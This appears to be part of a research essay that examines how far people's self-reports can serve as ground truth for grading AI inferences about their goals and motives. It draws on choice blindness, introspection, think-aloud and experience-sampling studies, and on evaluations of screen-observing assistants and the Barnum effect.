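*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment that made false reports obvious without brain recording. An experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter laid the photographs face down, slid the chosen one across the table and, on some trials, asked the participant to pick it up and explain the choice. Each of the 120 participants judged 15 pairs. For three of those pairs, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph and used sleight of hand to give the participant the face they had turned down.

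Participants reported only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. All forms of detection, including what people said in an interview afterwards, covered no more than 26% of the swaps. People detected somewhat more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. The experimenters named the effect *choice blindness*. *Choice Blindness* (2006) reports the same effect in a supermarket, where experimenters switched the jam or tea that shoppers had just preferred for the one they had rejected. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches.

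Most participants who accepted the wrong face explained why they had chosen it. Some of their reasons fit only the face in their hand, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others fit only the original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn. Three raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations no less detailed, emotional or certain than the rest.

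In the 2006 follow-up, with 80 new participants, Johansson and colleagues compared 163 explanations of swapped faces with 228 explanations of real choices. They counted the kinds of words people used and applied a statistical model of word meaning, and again found very few differences. An evaluator therefore cannot expect to identify a false explanation from its wording.

The experimenters also raise the more radical possibility that people confabulate explanations of their real choices. The similarity is weak evidence for that. A person holding a photograph who is asked "Why did you choose her?" can answer by describing what is attractive about the woman in it. Such answers would sound alike whether or not the person remembered the real reasons.

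### Not knowing and not saying

These experiments counted a swap as undetected unless the participant gave some sign of noticing, and nobody had told participants to speak up if something looked wrong. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, repeated the face experiment on computers with 32 people in Singapore. Participants reported 17% of swaps at the time, close to the original figure. But 75% had mentioned the swaps by the end, after a general question about whether they had noticed any problems. When the experimenters explained that some people had seen swapped faces, 81% said they were among them. Taya and colleagues caution that some of these late answers may be guesses. Even so, 7 of the 12 people who had reported one swap did not report a later one, though they already knew that swaps happened.

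*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments designed to distinguish failing to notice that a choice has been swapped from noticing but not reporting it. The 64 participants chose between pictures on a screen, and on eight of 30 trials the computer then showed the rejected picture as the chosen one. Participants saw the picture for five seconds before explaining their choice, while a camera measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Afterwards the experimenters revealed the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30. The first experiment used colour photographs and the second used black-and-white faces.

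| | Photographs (41 people, 328 swaps) | Faces (23 people, 184 swaps) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported at once | 56% | 60% |
| Identified afterwards | 84% | 43% |
| Neither | 7% | 26% |
| Identified afterwards, among swaps not reported at once | 83% | 29% |

For photographs, this is good evidence that participants could notice a swap without mentioning it. They identified 83% of the swaps they had not reported at the time, and wrongly picked only about 3% of the pairs that the computer had not swapped. Because the test came after the experimenters had revealed the trick, some people may have remembered which picture they chose and which one they explained, and realised only then that the two differed. But this cannot account for all of the results, because 30 of the 41 had already mentioned the changed pictures before the trick was revealed, when the experimenters asked whether anything about the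 experiment had struck them.

The case is weaker for faces, which the original experiment used. Participants identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported at the time, against a false-alarm rate of 9%. But they also failed to identify almost half of the swaps they had reported, so this test must miss many swaps that people noticed and then forgot.

The pupil measurements do not settle whether participants consciously noticed the swaps. Pupils widened more after swaps than after genuine choices, even when the participant said nothing. Grassi and colleagues interpret this as conscious surprise, whereas an earlier team that found the same thing attributed it to mental effort without awareness. With faces, pupils also widened at swaps that people neither reported nor identified later. Either those people noticed and forgot, or pupils can react to a mismatch without the person ever becoming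 aware of it.

The results also don't show that participants in the 2005 experiment noticed most swaps and kept quiet. People grow suspicious as swaps accumulate, and Grassi and colleagues used eight where the original experiment used three. At the first swap of a photograph, only 24% of participants spoke up, although 76% identified it later. Grassi and colleagues also made the swaps on a computer, not by sleight of hand. Someone who sees a card slide across the table has good reason to trust the card over their own memory, so the original method may have led more people to be really mistaken about their choice, as well as more to stay silent.

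Ten of the participants who saw photographs never reported a swap. Nine of them said afterwards that they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said that they had given reasons for choosing them. One participant reacted to the first two swaps with remarks like "Huh? I did not choose that" and then explained the choice anyway. These people did not believe what they were saying, so they were not confabulating, but an evaluator who recorded their answers would still have false labels.

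The two kinds of failure need different remedies. If people do not know why they acted, rewording the question will not help much, and the evaluator needs another kind of record. If they know but do not say, the evaluator can ask whether the choice on the screen is theirs before asking the reason for it, and can make "no" an easy answer. Grassi and colleagues recommend designs that make objecting as easy for participants as staying silent. But objections aren't always correct. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people who reached the outcome they wanted through a wrong movement rejected that outcome with very high confidence.

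Some participants fit neither description because they had hardly made a choice. One said that choosing between a swapped pair had been "a 50:50 decision". Such a person may come to prefer the second picture, just as someone idly browsing may form a plan when asked about it. The participant's explanation would then describe the new preference.

People are more likely to notice that their choice has been swapped when the choice matters to them. In studies that Grassi and colleagues review, children noticed about 85% of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate, and adults caught nearly all the changes to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. This suggests that a person's own account is a better check on an AI's inference that they want to change careers than on its inference about why they lingered over one pair of shoes.

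### Whether the false answer lasts

People who accept a false account of their own choice can sometimes still give the true one when asked again later. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) had 88 people rate how sympathetic 20 faces looked on a scale from 1 to 10. They then showed participants their ratings, three of which they had changed by three points, and asked them to justify some, including the changed ones. Participants caught 41% of the changes. The experimenters then disclosed that they had altered some ratings and asked for the original ones. Participants gave the altered number in under 3% of cases. They gave the exact original for 52% of the changes they had caught and 43% of those they had missed, a difference that could be due to chance. So people could defend a rating they had never given and still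 produce the real one, though some may have judged the face afresh and arrived at the same number.

Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, had a less encouraging result with beliefs about events. They showed 54 people a short film of a kidnapping and had them mark how far they agreed with statements such as "The older man wears glasses". The experimenters used removable stickers to alter three of each person's answers, then discussed these with the person as if they were genuine. Most participants accepted at least some of the altered answers as their own and justified them. In a second questionnaire about the film, a majority of those who had accepted altered answers changed their account to match the alterations, while few participants changed their account of details the experimenters had left alone. Sagana and colleagues had told people about the tampering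 before asking again, which may explain part of the difference in results.

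## Experiments in which people report their own reasons accurately

Nisbett and Wilson picked situations that were likely to mislead people, and the photograph experiments depended on a trick. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies with 1,144 people to find out how well people explain more ordinary choices. In three of them, 723 participants chose between homes or films and then described how they had decided. In the other two, 421 observers saw some of those participants' choices and tried to work out how the participants had made them.

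### Computing an answer key from a hundred choices

On each of 100 trials, participants saw two options in a table of nine attributes and had to wait seven seconds before choosing. The homes were invented and differed in attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The films were real, with ratings for qualities such as plot and dialogue, and participants later had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. At the start, Morris and colleagues asked participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not tell them they would be questioned about it.

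Afterwards, participants rated how much each attribute had mattered, ticked the ones they had cared about and named the one they had used most. They also rated how much they had used each of three shortcuts: deciding based on a single attribute, treating every attribute they considered as equally important, and noticing, for example, which home was bigger but not by how much.

The true weights had to come from the choices themselves. In the basic model, an option's value is

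V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where each x is the option's position on one attribute, from 0 to 1, and each w is the weight the person gives that attribute, from −1 to 1. The probability of choosing option A over option B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B)))

where β is larger for people who more consistently take the option with the higher value.

In an invented example with two attributes, home A scores 0.8 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, home B scores 0.3 and 0.9, and β is 4. Someone with a weight of 0.75 on size and 0.20 on the kitchen picks A with probability 0.70. If the two weights are swapped, the probability falls to 0.12. Picking A is therefore about six times as likely under the first set of weights, so it is evidence for that set. A computer used this kind of comparison to search for the weights that best explained all 100 choices. It ran the search separately for six methods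 of choosing: the full calculation and five shortcuts or combinations of shortcuts.

Only 40% of participants used the full calculation. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everybody did, so they may have counted accurate reports as mistakes. Morris and colleagues also tested their procedure on simulated choosers whose weights they knew. It recovered the weights almost perfectly and identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of the choosers.

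| | Homes, same pairs for everyone (237 people) | Homes, new pairs for each person (251) | Films (235) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| The same, for each person's top three attributes only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Described their method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

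Participants knew much more about which factors had mattered to them than about how they had combined those factors. They identified the right method more often than the one time in six expected from guessing, but most still got some part of it wrong. A traveller's own rating is a reasonable answer key for grading an AI's inference that the traveller cares more about price than about dates, but a poorer one for an inference that the traveller first rules out everything above a certain price.

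The observers saw all 100 choices of one participant, clicked the same buttons and answered the same questions about that person. Unlike the original participants, they earned a bonus for accuracy. Even so, their mean correlation was lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes (about 0.63) and 0.25 for films (about 0.32). This is a harder test of self-knowledge than the one with the job applicant's file, where the outsiders had only one-line descriptions. The observers' position also resembles that of an AI that has only a complete log of someone's choices.

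Morris and colleagues then described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. On average, they predicted a correlation of 0.44 for the weights. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by three scientists. Senior faculty were the furthest off, with an average of 0.32. The scientists were right about the method, predicting that 36% of participants would describe it correctly.

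### How far the result extends

Someone who based their choices on one attribute could score a perfect 1 just by naming it. Such people made up about half the participants in the home studies and 15% in the film study. They also benefited from the scoring, because the more clearly a person's choices fitted one method, the more weight the answer in the matching format received. A person who looked only at size, but rated several attributes as important, could still score well by naming size as the main one. However, the correlations remain high without these people, and Morris and colleagues report similar results from other ways of combining the answers.

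A more serious limit is that the table showed participants all the candidate reasons, and the questionnaire listed them again. The shoppers in the stocking study had no such list, and they would not have thought to include position, the factor that influenced them. The two results are compatible. Morris and colleagues randomized which home appeared on which side, so a mild preference for one side would have shown up only as noise in the fitted model. A participant could have reported nearly perfect weights and still been wrong to deny that position affected their choices.

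People also gave their reports straight after the last choice. Each choice took at least seven seconds, so even the first was usually little more than 15 minutes old. People can misremember their decisions sooner than that. In three experiments with 500 people, Sawa, Cremer and colleagues (*'I would not have done that'*, 2026) found that people selectively forgot their unsuccessful guesses within minutes without realizing it. Their errors suggested that they reconstructed a past decision partly from what they would decide now.

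The fitted weights are only estimates. The model assumes that people keep the same weights throughout and that attributes do not interact. They would interact for someone who minds traffic only when the kitchen faces the road. Morris and colleagues argue that such simplifications add noise, so people's real accuracy is probably higher than the correlations suggest. That is true of random errors, but a person who thinks of choosing as adding up points will describe it in the same terms as the model, and both may then leave out the same interaction. The formula for P(A) is also a version of noisy rationality, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot justify this kind of assumption.

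It is also uncertain how participants knew their weights. They may have observed themselves deciding, or they may have relied on a general belief such as "I'd hate a small home", which the observers could not share. Two findings are evidence against the second explanation. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the participant in characteristics such as age and background. An evaluator can use a correct report without knowing its source, but the source would matter when people act out of character, because a report based on a general belief would then be wrong, while one based on observing the decision could still be right.

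Finally, accuracy varied widely between participants. Some were almost perfect and others did worse than chance. Morris and colleagues gave them tests of attention and reasoning, as well as questionnaires about how well they understood themselves, and none of these reliably predicted who would be accurate. Evaluators therefore can't improve a self-report key by keeping only the people who say they understand themselves well. *Self-Interpretability* (2025), which describes training language models to report the weights behind their own choices, notes that some studies of people find accurate reports and others find less accurate ones.

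### Thinking aloud

Having people talk while they act can reduce the problem of memory. According to the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, this should work when participants say what is passing through their minds without explaining it. If the thoughts are already in words and held in short-term memory, saying them aloud should slow people down but not change their thinking. Explaining their thoughts requires them to come up with reasons they may not have been considering.

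Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, tested whether thinking aloud changes performance, using 24 students and four kinds of problem. Thinking aloud reduced accuracy by 14 percentage points when students added three-digit numbers in their heads. Ericsson and Simon's theory allows for this, because the sums already strain short-term memory. But thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 points when students chose the better of two gambles, where the theory predicted no change. Russo and colleagues suggest that students may have calculated more carefully because someone would hear their mistakes. Thinking aloud had no significant effect on visual puzzles, although the theory allows for one.

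Only six students thought aloud on each kind of problem, and later evidence is more favourable to the method. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* describes a meta-analysis of 94 studies in which voicing one's thoughts did not affect performance, but having to explain them improved it. Even an improvement is a problem for an evaluator, because it means explaining changed the thinking.

Russo and colleagues also asked students to recall their thoughts immediately after solving a problem. When the students saw only their own answer, they reported an average of 0.6 early steps per addition, compared with 3.6 when thinking aloud. When they saw the original problem again, they reported 5.2. The low figure suggests that students forgot steps. Russo and colleagues attribute the high one to students working out what they must have done. Some of the extra steps could be real, though, because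 students who were struggling to add and talk at once may have left steps out. Either way, the choice of reminder strongly affected the reports, and an evaluator who replays a screen recording while asking about intentions risks affecting the answers in the same way.

What people say aloud can also show that identical answers came from different thinking. *Tell Us What You Really Think* used the method on a test meant to measure reflection, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. Most but not all correct answers followed some reflection, and some people reflected and still gave the tempting answer. The need to read and classify all this speech used to restrict the method to small studies. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) proposes using language models to classify it. If the transcripts are used as an answer key for grading an AI, people should check a sample of the labels,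 because the labeling model and the AI under test may misread the same remarks.

### Guided interviews

In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) argue that people can recall how they made a choice if someone helps them. They repeated the swapped-photograph experiment with 30 students. Each student encountered up to three swaps, two of which followed the original procedure. In the other, the photograph stayed face down while an interviewer questioned the student for 17 to 45 minutes.

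The interviewer first asked the student to return to the moment of choosing, hear the question again and see the two faces. Questions about where the faces appeared and how large they were helped keep the memory vivid. The interviewer then went through the choice step by step, asking what the student had looked at first and what happened next, but avoided the word "why" because it tends to elicit justifications. Students gave far more detail this way, averaging 2,900 words instead of 208. One student compared the faces by mentally laying one over the other like a tracing, and another reported, "I imagine how she would react if I said hello".

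Students detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%) after a guided interview and 16 of 48 (33%) without one. These totals include swaps that students identified only later, in some cases after the experimenter had revealed the trick. Students pointed out 8 of 25 swaps (32%) on turning the photograph over if they had been interviewed and 5 of 48 (10%) if they had not, a smaller gap in percentage points.

This shows that people can remember a face for much longer than choice blindness suggests, but it is weaker evidence that the students accurately described how they chose. The interviewer kept asking them to picture the faces, and Petitmengin and colleagues credit this repeated recall for the higher detection rate. Someone can remember a face well and still be wrong about what made it attractive. An experimenter could test whether recall alone improves detection by having some students picture the faces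 for half an hour without discussing their choice. Petitmengin and colleagues also suggest recording eye movements, which would show whether people who say they looked at the left-hand face first really did.

The interviewer also knew which photographs were false. Petitmengin and colleagues reply that the recordings let anyone check that the interviewer never described a face, but tone and persistence are harder to check. Olivares, Vargas and colleagues (2015), in *Neurophenomenology revisited*, say that comparing results across interviewers is an unsolved problem for such methods, and propose a double-blind interview. *Can we trust the phenomenological interview?* quotes a more basic doubt from the philosopher Daniel Hutto, that people "might not even know what they are experiencing", which even skilled questioning would not fix.

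### Sampling at random moments

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt tries to capture experience before memory alters it. In his method, Descriptive Experience Sampling, a participant carries a beeper that goes off at random five or six times a day. They attend to what was in their mind at the moment of the beep, and an interviewer later discusses each moment with them. *Can Inner Experience Be Apprehended in High Fidelity?* explains that the interviewer coaches participants over repeated rounds because describing a single moment without generalising takes practice.

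The results can differ greatly from what people believe about themselves. In *Exploring the Ecological Validity of Thinking on Demand*, participants estimated beforehand that they spent 72% of their time talking to themselves silently, but they were doing so in 18% of the sampled moments. Brinthaupt, Morin and Uttl (2024), in *Comparing incomparables*, dispute Hurlburt's broader claim that questionnaires exaggerate inner speech. One of the questionnaires he used asks how often people talk to themselves in particular situations, which is different from the share of random moments in which they do so. This objection is weaker against the 72% figure because participants were estimating a share of their time.

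Random timing does not guarantee accurate reports either. The review *Inner Speech* describes an early study in which students filled in a short questionnaire after each beep and reported an inner monologue about three-quarters of the time. Hurlburt's method usually gives 20% to 25%. Both methods ask about random moments, so forgetting is unlikely to explain much of the gap. Hurlburt argues that untrained people report what they assume their thoughts are like. But his coaching could instead teach people to stop reporting inner speech, and there is no independent record of their thoughts to show which explanation is right.

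Brain scans offer partial support, because brain activity differs between the kinds of experience that people report. In a commentary on this work, McKelvie (2018) accepts that the method is disciplined but points out that its descriptions only aspire to be faithful. Proponents concede in *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics by Self-Report* that the beep disturbs the experience. This dispute may matter less for grading an AI than it seems, because a person may be sure that a thought was about Lisbon even if they are unsure whether it came in words.

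### When to trust a report

In the table below, a dagger (†) marks advice that rests on a direct test. The other advice extends results from similar cases. Evaluators will probably use the row on current goals most, but it has no dagger because these experiments tested reports of thoughts, weights and causes rather than goals.

| What the report is about | During the act or just after | Later, or about oneself in general | How to ask |
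|---|---|---|---|
| Current goal | Usually trust it | Trust it less, since the goal may have changed or formed when someone asked | "What were you trying to do?", before the person sees the AI's inference |
| Passing thought | Treat its form with caution, because two sampling methods gave 20–25% and about 75% for inner speech † | Distrust estimates of frequency, such as 72% where sampling found 18% † | Ask about one particular moment |
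| Weight given to a factor | Trust it if the factors are few and on display, with mean correlations of 0.57 to 0.86 † | Trust it less, since memory for decisions can change within minutes | Have the person rate each factor on a list † |
| Cause of the act | Distrust it if the cause is one that people would not suspect, such as an item's position † | Distrust it at least as much | Naming the suspected cause prompts some true admissions and some false ones † |

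## Self-report as the standard for AI inferences

To grade an AI's inferences against self-reports, an evaluator can ask people to describe their intentions without seeing the AI's inference (independent reports) or to judge the inference itself (endorsement ratings). Endorsement ratings are quicker, and nobody has to decide whether two differently worded sentences match, but the AI's wording can influence people's judgments.

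### Reports given without seeing the inference

Psychologists have graded guesses against independent reports since the early 1990s, when William Ickes and colleagues developed a test of *empathic accuracy*, the ability to infer what someone is thinking and feeling from moment to moment. As Hodges and colleagues describe it, researchers first film a person, called the target, in a conversation or interview. The target then watches the recording, which stops at moments the target picks or at regular intervals, and reports what they were thinking and feeling at each stop. Other people watch the recording with the same stops and write down their guesses about the target's thoughts and feelings. Independent coders then compare each guess with the target's report and score the match on a three- or four-point scale. Replaying the recording may lead targets to reconstruct some of their thoughts,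 as reminders seem to have done in the think-aloud experiments, but targets give their reports without having seen anyone's guess.

Scores on this test can be very low. Hodges and Kezer (2021), in *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, had 326 white American students guess the thoughts of nine men who had grown up in the Middle East. At least three coders rated each guess from 0, for different content, to 3, for the complete gist with nothing wrong. On a scale where a perfect score was 1, the average was 0.09, lower than in earlier studies. One man said aloud that he did not like to describe himself, and reported that he had been thinking about a recent idea of his, "don't follow yourself". A guess such as "he feels awkward talking about himself" would probably score 0 against that report, but he might well have said it was right if someone had shown it to him and asked.

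Even with independent reports, a good score may not reflect knowledge of the individual. Hodges and Kezer had 60 other students describe what a stereotypical Middle Eastern man would think when asked the interview questions. Guesses that resembled these stereotypes scored higher, although the researchers had expected them to be less accurate. They suggest that the stereotypes were milder than they had expected, and many were neutral or positive. An earlier study had found the same with new mothers. People correctly guessed that the mothers were thinking about lost sleep and love for their babies. Someone can therefore score well by knowing what a certain kind of person usually thinks in a certain situation, and language models have been trained on a great deal of text about that.

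Guesses that stayed close to what the man was saying aloud also scored higher. In earlier experiments that Hodges and Kezer review, people who only heard a recording did about as well as people who also saw it, and readers of a transcript did better than people who saw the picture without the words. This suggests that a transcript alone gives a language model much of the useful evidence.

In *Reading between the lines*, Oded, Rubin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4, Claude and Gemini the transcripts of videos in which people told complex emotional stories from their own lives. They had 127 students either read the same transcripts or watch the videos, where they could also use faces, gestures and tone of voice. The models judged the storytellers' emotions at least as accurately as the students did, for both positive and negative emotions.

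Human scores on the same stories make the result much easier to interpret. They give a baseline for judging a score of 0.09, which seems very low by itself, and a storyteller's vague or mistaken report should lower both the models' and the students' scores. But the comparison does not explain why the models did well. They may have noticed details particular to each storyteller, or they may have had a better idea of how people usually feel about such events.

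It is also uncertain how far skill at judging emotions extends to thoughts and intentions. Hodges and colleagues describe a variant of Ickes's test in which targets move a slider to show how positive or negative they felt throughout the recording. Other people use the slider to rate how they think the target felt, and their accuracy is usually the correlation between the two sets of ratings. In one study that used both tests, people's scores on the two were uncorrelated, although both tests grade answers against the target's own report. Knowing that someone felt hopeful while looking at flights may not help much in judging whether they plan to travel.

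When many people answer the same questions, their independent reports can also show whether an AI distinguishes one person from another. In the study by Ding and colleagues, predictions could be numerically close to the adolescents' actual scores without distinguishing between the adolescents. The correlation between predicted and actual scores reached 0.38 for how much the adolescents communicated about mental health, but it was close to zero or negative for five of the eight questionnaires.

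### Ratings of the AI's own statements

Recent evaluations of personal assistants mostly use endorsement. Before trying their program on people's screens, Shaikh and colleagues tested it on email. Eighteen people each gave it their 200 most recent messages, and it wrote statements about each person. Each participant then judged 30 statements as accurate or inaccurate, ten from the full program and ten from each of two simplified versions. One version could revise its recent statements but could not search for relevant older ones, and the other wrote statements from one email at a time. Participants also compared sets of statements from different versions and chose the better one.

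| Version | Judged accurate | Comparisons won | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | 76% | 62% | 0.17 |
| No search for older statements | 73% | 46% | 0.36 |
| One email at a time | 74% | 42% | No confidence given |

The versions were almost equally accurate, and the differences could be due to chance. Shaikh and colleagues had expected this. They point out that a program can easily be accurate by sticking to obvious statements, such as that the person is using a computer, and they call accuracy alone "too trivial a task". So they also asked people to compare the versions' statements, and the full program did clearly better. But people may prefer one set of statements because it is more interesting or better written, so a preference is not evidence that the statements are truer.

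The *Brier score* measures how well the program's stated confidence matches the verdicts. If the program attaches confidence p to a statement, and y is 1 when the person accepts the statement and 0 when they reject it, the score for n statements is

Brier = (1/n) × Σ(p − y)²

A statement with confidence 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if the person accepts it and 0.81 if they reject it, so lower scores are better. A program that gave every statement a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25. If people accept 76% of a program's statements and it gave each one a confidence of 0.76, it would score 0.76 × 0.24² + 0.24 × 0.76², or about 0.18.

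The full program's score of 0.17 is therefore hardly better than it would get by giving every statement the same well-chosen confidence. When Shaikh and colleagues ran the program on five people's screens for five days, participants judged 79% of the statements accurate, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every statement a confidence of 0.5. However, most of the error came from too little confidence in statements that people accepted. In the email study, people accepted every statement to which the program gave its maximum confidence, so its confidence helped identify the safest ones. Underconfidence also does less harm in an assistant than overconfidence, because an underconfident assistant can ask before acting.

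Many of these statements describe what a person does rather than why. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, built a program to infer motives. It collects observations from several days of screen activity, looks for groups that conflict or form a pattern, and writes an explanation of each group. It then looks for patterns among the explanations. From one participant's screen, Shaikh and colleagues' program produced the statement that he used a timer website during his work sessions. The new program concluded that his productivity tools signalled an intention to work but did not always direct what he did. A browsing log could confirm that he used the timer website, but it could not confirm this conclusion.

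Nine people rated equal numbers of statements from the two programs on scales from −3 to +3. The new program's statements averaged 1.17 for revealing "something important about who I am, not just what I do", and the older program's averaged −0.37. The new program's statements averaged 1.30 for accuracy, and the older program's averaged 1.72. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but with only nine raters, the study could easily have missed a real loss.

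Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, inferred life goals, such as building a professional identity outside one's degree. Their program observed 14 people's computer use for a week. It grouped what they did into actions, then into recurring activities and finally into long-term goals. Participants rated 80% of the goals as accurate (1 or higher on a scale from −3 to +3). They also rated 79% of the goals from each of two simpler versions as accurate, one of which inferred goals directly from screenshots.

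Only the full version used participants' own descriptions of their roles, pressures and priorities. Participants judged that 87% of the goals reflected their priorities when the program used these descriptions, compared with 73% when it didn't. The descriptions may have helped the program interpret its observations, but participants may also have been recognising what they had written. One complained that the program relied too heavily on the description when interpreting mundane actions.

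In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026), eighteen regular ChatGPT users rated 215 inferences that a program made from their own chat histories. They gave 77.2% of the inferences at least 4 out of 5 for accuracy. This figure does not estimate the accuracy of all the program's inferences, because the rated ones were not a random sample. Participants picked about half of them because they stood out, and the program selected the rest as sensitive.

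People did reject some inferences for good reasons. One participant had pasted a job description into ChatGPT, and the program took a detail in it to be true of the participant. Another had asked for something once, and the program described it as a habit. Such errors are easy to notice because they concern concrete facts. It is less clear what could have led the first participant to reject an inference that they wanted more recognition at work.

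The acceptance rates in these studies, including those for the simplified versions, range from 73% to 80%, whether the evidence was email, screenshots or conversations and whether the statements concerned habits or life goals. The studies used different rating scales, so the similarity may be a coincidence. It could also mean that people tend to accept about three-quarters of the plausible statements a program generates about them.

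### Why people accept statements about themselves

In an experiment published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test and later handed each of them a description supposedly based on their answers. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated its accuracy above 4 on average. They had all received the same description, which Forer had taken largely from an astrology book. The tendency to see general statements as a good description of oneself in particular is now known as the Forer effect or Barnum effect. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) uses it to help explain why people on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu call the chatbot DeepSeek's fortunes "scarily" accurate. Users match general statements to the details of their own lives, and those who are impressed are more likely to post about it.

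Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, found that people also rated predictions about themselves as more valid, reliable, useful and personalised when the predictions were favourable. Her 238 participants answered questionnaires about astrology and personality, played a simulated investment game, and then read predictions about their future investing that supposedly came from an AI, from astrology and from personality psychology. Lee had made up the predictions and randomly assigned participants to receive favourable or unfavourable ones. Those who put more faith in the AI's predictions also tended to put more in the astrological ones, and a more reflective style of thinking made no significant difference.

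Some of the statements that participants accepted in the email study would suit almost anybody. The program inferred that one person valued their privacy and was interested in how their personal information was used, and that another knew investing could lose money. One participant recommended using the program "instead of asking for zodiac signs", and participants more than once compared it to an online personality quiz. The 76% includes both these general statements and much more specific ones, such as that someone was annoyed by notifications from the website Academia.edu.

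A statement about someone's motives can be hard to reject even if it is neither flattering nor bland. Zhao and colleagues' program looks for tensions, so some of its statements have two sides. For example, it described one participant as showing initiative when helping others but avoiding decisions about her own career. Most people can remember occasions that fit each half of that description. The description may still be perceptive, but her agreement is weak evidence of that unless other people would reject the same description of themselves.

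Sapkota and colleagues mention the Barnum effect as a risk in their study. Participants could trace each goal to the activities and screenshots behind it, but several accepted goals without checking because they found them validating. The full version often worded goals in a way that people would like. It described one student as "asserting creative and technical agency" by developing a game, whereas the version that worked directly from screenshots said he was refining how the game felt to play. The first description is partly a compliment, while the student could probably judge the second by remembering his week.

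Suggestion can affect an answer even when a statement is neither vague nor flattering. In the choice blindness experiments, people gave reasons for preferring a face they had turned down, and people reading an AI's account of their motives are in a similar situation. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) reports how often people side with a model that contradicts them. Participants made their own decisions about access requests and later gave their opinion of a model's decisions, which differed from theirs in 611 cases.

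| Participant's own decision | Cases | Later agreed with the model | Disagreed | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 326 | 60% | 31% | 10% |
| Allow once | 65 | 65% | 25% | 11% |
| Deny | 220 | 27% | 64% | 9% |
| All | 611 | 49% | 42% | 9% |

The model was wrong in all 611 cases when judged by people's independent decisions, but right in almost half of them when judged by endorsement. People did not simply defer to the model, because they usually stood by a refusal. Some of those who changed their minds may have answered carelessly the first time and then noticed a good reason for the model's choice. If so, their later answer is a better record of what they want, though still a poor record of what they wanted when they first decided.

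### Discovery and persuasion

Programs that infer motives are most impressive when people learn something new from them. One man in Zhao and colleagues' study said the program had used things he did unconsciously, such as his tone and how much effort he put in, to infer something about him that he had never considered. A participant in the life-goals study said one version used "descriptors that I would never use to describe myself if asked", but that perhaps they should start using them.

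Neither participant could have supplied this answer in an independent report. If the inferences were true, scoring them against independent reports would have counted them as errors. Scoring them by endorsement would have counted them as successes even if the program had talked the participants into a false view of themselves. Whether the inference is true or false, the person reads a statement, finds that it makes sense of things they remember, and says yes with some surprise. Asking how sure they are is unlikely to distinguish true inferences from false ones, since the experiments on self-knowledge found that people can be confident about false accounts of their choices.

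What a person knew or said before seeing an inference can help in grading it. A participant in Zhao and colleagues' study said of one insight, "this is something that would take a therapist multiple meetings". She also said that she had often talked to her spouse about the matter, though never in such good words. Those conversations came before the program wrote anything, so they are evidence that the program had put an existing thought into words. Her spouse could have described them to an evaluator without seeing the program's statement.

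The evidence is weaker for the program's inference that one man often judged himself by external measures. The program based this on his habits of checking Instagram likes, programming rankings and other people's salaries. He knew that he did all three, but would not have linked them. His memory confirms the habits, but not that they have a common motive. He might check salaries because he is about to negotiate his own.

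Another participant nearly accepted a problem he did not think he had. The program described the time he spent cooking with friends as in tension with his research, and implied that this was harmful. He asked himself, "Is my life in disarray because I cook too much?" He decided that the tension was real but that the program was wrong to present it as harmful. A less confident person might have agreed with the program, which would have raised its accuracy score.

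Asking people to state their intentions before they see and rate the AI's inferences would at least identify the uncertain cases. If someone says that they want to change careers, and then agrees with an AI that inferred it, the AI's wording cannot explain the match. If they say nothing about careers and then agree, they may have forgotten to mention it, realized it only when they read the inference, or accepted a suggestion. An evaluator can report these two groups separately. Some of the second group will still be ordinary correct inferences, because people won't mention everything they want in answer to an open question.

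### Statements written about other people

An evaluator can estimate how much of an acceptance rate comes from vague statements and agreeable raters by also asking people to rate statements written about someone else. Suppose a program writes ten statements about each of 20 people. Each person rates the ten statements about themselves and ten about other participants, in random order and without knowing which are which. The evaluator first removes names and other details that would reveal who a statement is about.

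Suppose people accept 152 of the 200 statements about themselves (76%) and 120 of the 200 about strangers (60%). They would evidently have accepted most of what the program wrote even if it had never seen their data. Only the difference of 16 percentage points is evidence that the program learned something specific to them. The highest possible difference was 40 points, so the program achieved 16/40, or 40%, of the possible improvement. This is the same calculation as Cohen's kappa, with acceptance of strangers' statements in place of chance agreement.

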